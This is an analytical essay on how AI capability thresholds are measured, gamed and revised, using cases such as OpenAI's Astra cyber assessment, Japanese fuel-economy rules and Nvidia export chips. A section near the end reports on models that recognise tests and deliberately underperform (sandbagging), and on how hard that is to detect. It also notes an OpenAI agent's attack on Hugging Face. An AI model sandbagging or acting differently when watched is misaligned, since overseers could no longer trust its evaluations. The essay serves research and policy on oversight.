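Anterola and colleagues want their cyber threshold to apply when a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. They fix the number of runs in advance. To keep the decision from "turning on a single noisy draw", they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a success rate. A model crosses the threshold if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

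This rule does not give the protection they want. The lower end is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. For one success in ten runs, it is the solution of

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025,

which is p ≈ 0.0025, or a quarter of a percent. That is above zero, so the model crosses the threshold. The same happens after one success in a hundred runs or a thousand. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success", and the confidence interval adds nothing.

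One genuine success proves that a model's true success rate is above zero, which is an argument for counting a single success as crossing the threshold. But under this rule, the number of runs becomes an unstated part of the threshold. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 10% chance of crossing it in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. Fixing the number of runs in advance stops testers from continuing until they get the result they want, but it does not justify the number chosen.

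A better rule would set the lowest success rate that matters and require the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate to be above it. Suppose that rate is 5%, and the regulator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for a model exactly at that rate. A model would then need at least three successes in ten runs. GPT-5.5 had two, so it would not cross the threshold. Mythos Preview would cross it with either its latest result of six or its earlier result of three.

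Anterola and colleagues chose not to name a rate, but the number of runs in their rule implies one. The table shows how often a model would cross the threshold under different rules.

| Runs | Successes required | Chance of crossing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of crossing if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 89% |
| 10 | 2 | 9% | 62% |
| 10 | 3 | 1% | 32% |
| 30 | 5 | 2% | 74% |
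| 50 | 6 | 4% | 95% |

With ten runs, the stricter rule misses about two-thirds of the models that succeed 20% of the time. Only more runs can reduce both kinds of error. A regulator who is more worried about misses could apply temporary safeguards after the first success, then order 40 more runs and keep the safeguards if the total reaches six successes.

These calculations account only for chance variation between runs of the same test. The range simulates one corporate network, so even a thousand runs would not show how a model would perform against a different one.

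### What better elicitation would add

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. A low score may reflect a poor harness instead of a weak model.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the test range by up to 59%. A gain of that size would take a model from 10 of the 32 steps to about 16. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that results improved log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in budget added about the same number of steps. If that pattern continued, a budget of a billion tokens would bring the model in this example to about 22 steps.

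McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect on seven benchmarks with up to 12 models. They used larger budgets, summaries that let a model keep working after its memory fills up, and repeated attempts at an answer. The gains from larger budgets varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
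|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

To estimate whether an even larger budget would help, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope of the curve at the largest budget they tested:

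slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is 3 ÷ log₁₀(50 ÷ 25), or about 10 points. A slope below 1 point is treated as a sign that the curve has nearly levelled off.

On a set of 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. On the test range, the scores of three of five models were still rising at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one. Scores can also level off because of the harness, for example if it limits the number of steps.

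A regulator could build this slope into the guard band. Suppose the cut-point is a score of 50%, the slope at the largest budget is 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, and a serious attacker could use ten times the largest budget. The regulator should then treat a measured score of 40% as having reached the threshold, before adding a margin for chance. This assumes the slope stays the same beyond the largest budget, which becomes less certain as the attacker's budget grows.

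Elicitation can involve retries and feedback as well as larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points if the testers told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 if they did not. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so testing with feedback is more realistic for hacking than for advice on a laboratory procedure that may take weeks.

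Newer models also gained more from large budgets. A threshold with a fixed budget may therefore become more lenient over time, because it measures a smaller and smaller share of what the best models can do. Anterola and colleagues want to fix the budget to make results comparable, while McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report results across a range of budgets. Testers can do both by stating the score at the fixed budget and using the scores at other budgets to decide whether they can rule out that a model has reached the level.

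Testers can tune a harness too closely to the test. METR guards against this by choosing and adjusting the harness on a small development set of tasks before running the model on the others.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI used a rule-out standard for Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that the results of preliminary tests and expert assessments were strong enough that it could not rule out its "Critical" level for hacking, which concerns attacks on many well-protected systems without human help.

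Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* points out that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Even so, the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra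 also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety without suggesting ideas. It broke into a copy of a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

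The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Whether Astra met the wording depends on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems are "many", both of which OpenAI had to judge.

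### Judgement in place of a number

OpenAI's biology tests show more clearly how it combines scores with judgement. It uses four tests for its "High" level, each with an indicative cut-off based on human experts' results. Because Astra refuses to answer some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, which gives a cautious upper estimate.

| Test | Cut-point | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
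|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the multiple-choice test, Astra is 17 points below the cut-point if refusals count as wrong and 10 points above it if they count as correct. OpenAI used the higher figure, concluded that Astra was above three of the four cut-points, and treated the model as High as a precaution. It noted that laboratory studies with people might later change this conclusion. Astra was below the cut-points for the higher "Critical" level in biology on all four current tests, so OpenAI ruled that level out. But it acknowledged that three of those cut-points were difficult to set, and it had relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

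Anthropic made a similar precautionary decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's biological threshold. In later uplift trials, Opus 4.5 fell just short of the warning value, but the trials were too small to show whether the model was actually above or below it.

The main argument for judgement is that experts can correct for a misleading score. Under a fixed cut-point on ExploitBench, Astra's 100% would have counted in full, although the model had probably seen some of the answers. Experts can also weigh evidence that no benchmark includes, such as a working attack on a real browser. And they can act on preliminary results, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra more than three weeks before finishing its assessment.

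Judgement also makes it easier for a company to reach the answer it prefers. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's expert tests, because the company withheld the product names and methods while the products' makers fixed the flaws. A company under more commercial pressure could have cited Irregular's results to argue that a similar model was below Critical. In Astra's case, OpenAI accepted delays and tighter restrictions, but one decision against its own interest does not show how it would decide next time. OpenAI also decided for itself that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

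A rule can limit this freedom without ignoring expert evidence. For example, a test score could trigger the safeguards automatically. Company experts could then add safeguards on their own, but remove them only if an outside body agreed. The EU's compute threshold works similarly, because a provider above it needs the Commission's agreement to avoid the extra duties.

Another option is to assume that every new model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described planning and testing as though each new model could reach its High level for hacking. This makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it has to prepare the same protection for weaker models.

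### How much time a warning line gives

A warning line is a lower cut-point that gives developers and regulators time to prepare before models reach the threshold itself. If the measured quantity doubles at a steady pace, the time it gives is

lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ warning line).

The base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the warning line is the number of doublings between them, which is 2 if the warning line is a quarter of the threshold. Recent estimates put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about four months, and METR itself estimated 89 days in January 2026, for models since 2024.

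| Warning line, as a share of the threshold | Lead time if doubling takes 4 months | Lead time if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| 1/4 | 8 months | 5.8 months |
| 1/8 | 12 months | 8.8 months |
| 1/16 | 16 months | 11.7 months |

The actual warning can be shorter because models improve in jumps, and the first one to pass a warning line may already be well beyond it. If the threshold is 16 hours, a warning line at a quarter of that is 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 4.9 hours, came out on 24 November 2025, and Mythos Preview, with an estimated 17.4 hours, followed 134 days (4.4 months) later.

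Testing also uses up some of the time. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it published its result for Opus 4.5 on 19 December. A regulator relying on that result would have had 109 days before Mythos Preview came out. Developers can test their own models earlier, which is a reason to require them to report that a model has crossed a threshold before they release it.

Measurement error reduces the lead time further. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about twice the estimate. To be confident that a model had not passed a warning line at 4 hours, a regulator would have to act at an estimate of about 2 hours. That is one doubling earlier, so a guard band of this size shortens the warning by three to four months.

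### How long safeguards take

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. Much of the work was done before that announcement, so the release does not show that a month's warning is enough. The company had been strengthening its protection against hacking with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as High. The High level in effect gave OpenAI about seven months' warning before it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

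Even with this preparation, the safeguards disrupted development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The pause was partly a response to an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI's largest planned run did not restart until 28 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

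Other safeguards may take longer, especially those that depend on governments or on new physical security. If protection takes a year to build and horizons double every four months, the warning line for a 16-hour threshold has to be at 2 hours. If horizons double every 89 days, it has to be at about 56 minutes. A company that can stop its own training depends less on an early warning because it can wait until the safeguards are ready, but a regulator can't wait if other developers continue.

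### How long a test stays useful

A warning line works only if the test can still measure models when they reach the threshold, and tests now saturate in about the time it takes to put safeguards in place. METR's current task suite dates from January 2026, and on 8 May METR warned about measurements above 16 hours. OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used to identify models at the High level for hacking because scores were too close to the maximum. One of the replacements, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, was nearly saturated when OpenAI first reported it. Astra solved 99.2% of the problems when given four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

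AISI began tracking models' cyber abilities in 2023 with simple questions in a chat, then moved to hacking challenges and later to simulated networks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now probably need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests are harder to build and will probably cost more, and their results depend partly on how skilled the defenders are.

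Making tasks longer also becomes impractical. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. A suite that measures reliably up to 16 hours today would by then need tasks of about 1,000 hours. Timing one person on one such task would take about half a working year, and the horizon would more than double again in that time.

Regulators cannot use a saturated test to rule out a higher level, so they need a replacement before the old test saturates. They also need to run both tests on the same models for a while to find the matching cut-point on the new one. OpenAI did this when it replaced two of its biology tests for the Critical level, reporting Astra's results on the old tests for the last time alongside its results on the replacements.

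## How thresholds are gamed and moved

Guard bands and repeated runs protect against chance measurement errors, but they do little to stop a developer from deliberately keeping a measured value below the threshold or changing the threshold itself.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

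Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms. The most basic, which they call regressional, needs no dishonesty. A test score M is the true ability G plus some error:

M = G + error.

If a developer trains ten similar versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest hacking score, that version is probably better at hacking than its score suggests, because selecting for a low score also selects for measurement error that happens to lower it. For example, if ability and error vary equally and both follow bell curves, a model that scores 2 points below average is, on average, only 1 point below average in ability.

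In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, selection pushes the measure outside the range in which it tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as hard to anticipate because the change is often sudden. A threshold that triggers a duty creates less of this pressure than one that earns a reward, because a developer avoiding the duty can stop just below the line. But competition for better models still pushes AI beyond the tested range.

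The causal form arises when the regulator's action changes the relationship between the proxy and what it is meant to measure. For example, building many windmills in one place slows the wind that their builders were counting on. Similarly, a limit on training compute encourages developers to get more ability from each operation, which makes compute a worse guide to ability.

The adversarial form involves people whose goals differ from the regulator's. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the breeder's new goal as the old goal plus the regulator's measure. That formula describes a reward. For a duty that applies from a cut-point c, it becomes

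new goal = old goal − D if M ≥ c, and the old goal otherwise,

where D is the cost of the duty. Only developers near the line then have much reason to respond. One that plans to use 1.05 × 10^25 operations can avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk by training about 5% less, while one that plans five times the cut-point would have to give up most of the run. The expected result is a cluster of products on the side of the line with lighter duties, which economists call bunching.

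*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The objection is fair for AI thresholds, because redesigning a model, choosing which scores to publish and rewriting the threshold would all count as adversarial but need different remedies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimising the measure doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. Japan's fuel-economy rules led to the strong form.

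### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy targets get easier in steps as cars get heavier. Until the government changed the rules in 2009, for example, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre at a weight of 1,520 kg. A carmaker with a slightly lighter car could get the easier target by adding a few kilograms.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, with 1,100 to 1,700 versions on sale each year. They counted the versions in each 10 kg band of weight and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the lines between weight classes. The curve estimates how many versions would have been in each band without the rule. They raised the curve below each line until its total matched the actual total, because any extra cars at the line must have come from lighter designs.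 They assumed that no car had moved up by more than one class, which keeps the estimated weight gains low.

| Line under the old rules | Target below and above the line (km per litre) | Cars at the line, as a multiple of the expected number | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 and 16 | 2.4 | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16 and 13 | 2.5 | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 | 115 kg |
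| 1,770 kg | 10.5 and 8.9 | 3.5 | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 | 121 kg |

Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of cars heavier, by 110 kg on average. The most convincing evidence is that when the government moved the lines in 2009, the clusters moved to the new lines. The government also introduced a tax incentive with the same lines that year, so the later clusters could reflect either policy. A peer-reviewed version published in 2018 again found that weight rose in response to the rule.

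Heavier cars use more fuel, which the rule was meant to reduce, and they are more dangerous to other road users. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the added danger at about $2,000 per affected car, or $1 billion a year. This rough estimate depends heavily on the value they assign to a life.

The weight classes also had a benefit, because a single target for all cars would have cost makers of heavy cars much more than makers of light ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulation, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target when companies could not trade credits, although the added weight cancelled part of the gain. American rules set targets along a sloping line based on a car's size instead of in steps. This removes the reason to cluster at particular sizes, but every increase in size still earns a slightly easier target.

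Firms do not game every threshold. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that American livestock farms stayed small to avoid stricter rules. They also cite a study that found no sign of firms changing their size to avoid the Clean Air Act.

Their method would be hard to apply to AI because only a few models come close to any compute threshold, whereas at 1,520 kg alone they counted 285 more versions than the roughly 104 they expected. AI developers also often do not publish how much compute they used. A cluster of models just below 10^25 could therefore go unnoticed.

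### Chips built to fit the export limits

The chip designer Nvidia has adapted its products to American export limits several times. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

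Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second with other chips. It made the H800 by slowing the connection on its newer H100 in the same way. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so lowering one was enough to avoid it. The slower connection did not prevent advanced work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software written to reduce the traffic between chips.

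In October 2023, the department dropped the connection speed from the definition and added limits that combined the processing score with the chip's area. This covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 (148 × 16), just under the 2,400 at which the controls began for a chip as densely built. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing speed, but it could read its memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. The new definition did not count memory speed, which matters a great deal when a finished model generates text.

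Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned to get around the threshold "the very next day". The government did not require a licence for the H20, or for other chips that matched its memory or connection speed, until April 2025. That revision took 18 months, compared with a year for the first.

The government then loosened the limits for political reasons. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all, and the next month it agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory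 speed of 4.8 terabytes per second.

Nvidia complied with each definition as written. When a limit is exact and published, a manufacturer can change a product just enough to comply, without weakening any property that the definition leaves out. AI developers can adapt to compute thresholds in a similar way, for example through distillation.

### Pressure in both directions

AI developers want high scores on some tests, such as programming, because they attract customers, and low scores on others, such as hacking, because high scores can bring obligations. Programming and hacking skills overlap, so a developer cannot easily raise one and lower the other, but it can choose how hard to try on each test and which results to publish.

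Contamination, which happens when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers, raises scores. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models descriptions of software faults from a popular programming benchmark, without the code, and asked which file contained each fault. They were right up to 76% of the time on projects in the benchmark, but at most 53% of the time on other projects. The gap suggests that the models had partly memorised the benchmark's projects, although some of it could be because the other projects were less familiar or harder to guess.

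Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous ability, as may have happened with Astra on ExploitBench, while too little effort by the testers makes it look safer. A regulator should therefore worry more about contamination when it uses a score to conclude that a model has a dangerous ability, and more about weak testing when it uses a score to conclude that a model lacks one.

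Selective reporting can distort results even if every published score is reported accurately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, though the leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study. If 27 equally good versions have scores with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could test many versions and publish only the lowest score.

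Less testing time also tends to produce lower scores. According to The Decoder, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had cut its safety reviews considerably. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can run more tests in less time, but it does not replace experts who spend weeks improving a harness.

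### Delaying or splitting a release

A threshold on the speed of progress depends on dates as well as scores, and a developer controls its release dates. Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule under which a company crosses the threshold if its models improve at five times the earlier trend. For an earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, the threshold is 82.

Suppose a company finishes a model that scores 30 points more than the one it released 120 days earlier.

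| Release plan | Gain and interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 30 points in 120 days | 5.6 |
| Wait two weeks | 30 points in 134 days | Just under 5 |
| Release a weakened version at once | 20 points in 120 days | 3.7 |
| Then release the full model three months later | 10 points in 91 days | 2.4 |

A company can avoid the threshold by delaying the release two weeks or splitting it in two. Either way, its researchers can use the full model from day 120, so AI research may be accelerating just as fast as it would without the delay or the split.

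Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is delaying a release to game a threshold or out of caution. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A delay like this makes public progress look slower, whatever the motive. Regulators could instead date each model from the day staff first use it for research, but they would need access to internal records. METR had such access to the scores of unreleased models when it studied Anthropic.

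A company can also delay safety reporting by calling a publicly available model "experimental." Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public under that label in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety and performance report, about three weeks later. A rule that applies when a company "releases" a model therefore has to define release by who can use the model.

### Models that recognise a test

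A model can also distort a measurement by performing worse on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and they use the same term when the people who run the test cause the poor performance. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case the score is accurate for the test but a poor guide to the model's behaviour in normal use.

Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 sources. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on it. But when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognition,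 harmful behaviour increased in some of the tests.

Attempts to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, have had limited success. In an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute and partners published in December 2025, one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that looked only at the models' answers failed. Brief extra training restored the sandbagging models to full strength, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. This uncertainty may matter less for a threshold, because a regulator mainly needs to know what the model can do at full strength.

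The exercise used models that people had trained to underperform. A model that learned to underperform on its own might be easier or harder to catch.

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI, this works better when a model states an intention to cheat than when it omits it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now advises developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set "blocking thresholds" for this. Developers would use such a threshold to check whether their other measurements are still usable. OpenAI's 2025 framework treated sandbagging only as a research category and set no capability threshold for it.

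### Companies that rewrite their own thresholds

A company with a voluntary framework can change the threshold instead of the model. A photo caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition grew, but it does not name the nine. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to assess.

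In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the four levels in its framework to two, High and Critical, and removed persuasion as a category. It argued that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not. thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that the old Critical level described content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. An ability that strong could plausibly cause severe harm, even if society also has to respond in other ways. The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and kept its own safeguards stronger.

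*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the new framework as not "much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI had committed to halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it put off specifying them. When Astra approached that level in August 2026, the company therefore had to write the standard while deciding whether its own model met it.

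Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 pledge to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from its competitors. It also makes the company's safeguards depend partly on what those competitors do, and any company in the race could make the same argument.

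The February policy also dropped hacking as a category. Earlier versions had listed it as an ability to investigate, so the change removed no formal threshold. The timing was still unfortunate, because six weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete the UK institute's simulated attack.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026. According to Axios, most of the framework dated from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching its Critical levels. OpenAI said its new safety measures were part of a wider tightening, not simply a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that carried out the attack, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now monitors reinforcement learning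 for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which in practice creates a new threshold with an earlier model as the cut-point.

No new version of the framework appears to have followed by mid-November. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. The ideal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. The Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October, is a separate document about how models should behave (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

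Like other forms of expert judgement, safety cases can use evidence that a fixed threshold leaves out, but they let the company decide for each model which argument is good enough.

A company learns that a threshold is poorly worded when a model gets close to it, so a revision at that point isn't necessarily evasion. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic made its threshold for the speed of AI progress harder to meet, but it still declared the threshold met in November. Outsiders could judge revisions better if companies applied the old and new rules to the same models and published both results. OpenAI (2026) did something similar with its tests. After releasing Astra, it changed some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions to the system card.

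### Hidden tests

Keeping questions secret prevents developers from training on the answers. A company also cannot pick the luckiest score if testers limit how many versions it can submit. Comparing results on public and secret questions can reveal contamination, though a gap between them does not prove it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40% without the public tasks, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

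A test kept from the public may still be available to the developer whose model it evaluates. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems, which Epoch AI made clear only after criticism. Epoch then prepared a set of problems that OpenAI could not see. Hidden tests also become less secret with use, because running a model through its developer's service shows the questions to the developer. Hiding the questions does not protect against sandbagging, because a model can deliberately underperform on questions it has never seen.

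### Independent auditors

An auditor can check how hard the developer tried, repeat its tests and ask for unpublished results. The auditor's independence matters as much as its access. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors at random for some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Under the ordinary system, the pollution readings that auditors reported clustered just below the legal limit, although many factories were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

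AI auditing still resembles the ordinary system in some respects. OpenAI had to approve METR's published report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic chose what to redact from METR's study of its research. Random assignment would be harder in AI auditing, because few organisations can test the most advanced models.

### The highest level shown by any measure

If a model is assigned the highest level that any of several measures indicates, lowering one measure no longer helps a developer get a lower level. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes this rule for deciding who may use an AI system. Its three tiers are for learning, exploration and frontier work. Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record.

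A low value on one axis cannot offset a high value on another. A system offered for education, for example, still gets a higher tier if it can act for long periods without supervision. High training compute can raise a system's tier, but low compute does not prove that the system is harmless. Under a rule-out standard, regulators can place a system one tier higher until its developer shows that the safeguards work.

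Because each added measure can raise a model's level but never lower it, adding measures catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose four measures each miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, all four miss a dangerous model 0.8% of the time (0.3^4), and at least one flags a harmless model 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4).

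However, errors are rarely independent. If a model hides its ability on every test, four tests are little better than one. The rule works best with measures that fail for different reasons. Training compute and records of real attacks, for example, don't depend on the model's effort.

Toh and Jain also warn that a test of one model does not cover modified copies. Researchers have removed the safety training from a downloadable 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. A model that anyone can download should therefore not get a lower level for refusing test tasks.

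The proposal suggests reusing the thresholds in existing company frameworks. If the tiers followed those documents, a company could change its own model's tier by rewriting its framework.

### Thresholds set outside the company

A developer cannot move a threshold alone if it is set in law or in a common standard. Toh and Jain describe legal thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse, and recommend an independent body that publishes the criteria and certifies each system's tier. Legal and company thresholds can coexist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) follows the legal compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can therefore rewrite the Preparedness Framework without changing its legal duties.

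Governments also move thresholds, as they did for Nvidia's chips, and companies can lobby them to do so. But a legislature or agency usually has to publish its decision, and it has less reason than a developer to favour a particular model. If developers design models to fall just below a threshold, a government can let an agency act on any that are as dangerous as those above it. The European Commission already has this power for general-purpose models. The power makes the threshold less predictable for developers, but they can no longer rely on staying just below it.

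## How levels are misread

A threshold that nobody has gamed can still mislead, because most people see only the level and have to guess what it means. Hurricane forecasters have long faced this problem. The United States has sorted hurricanes into five categories since the 1970s. In Guzzo's *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge*, the geoscientist Jennifer Collins observes that people frequently use the category to decide whether to evacuate.

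### A wind scale for storms that kill with water

The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* rates a hurricane only by its maximum sustained wind speed.

| Category | Wind speed (miles per hour) | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 22 |
| 2 | 96–110 | 15 |
| 3 | 111–129 | 19 |
| 4 | 130–156 | 27 |
| 5 | 157 and above | No upper limit |

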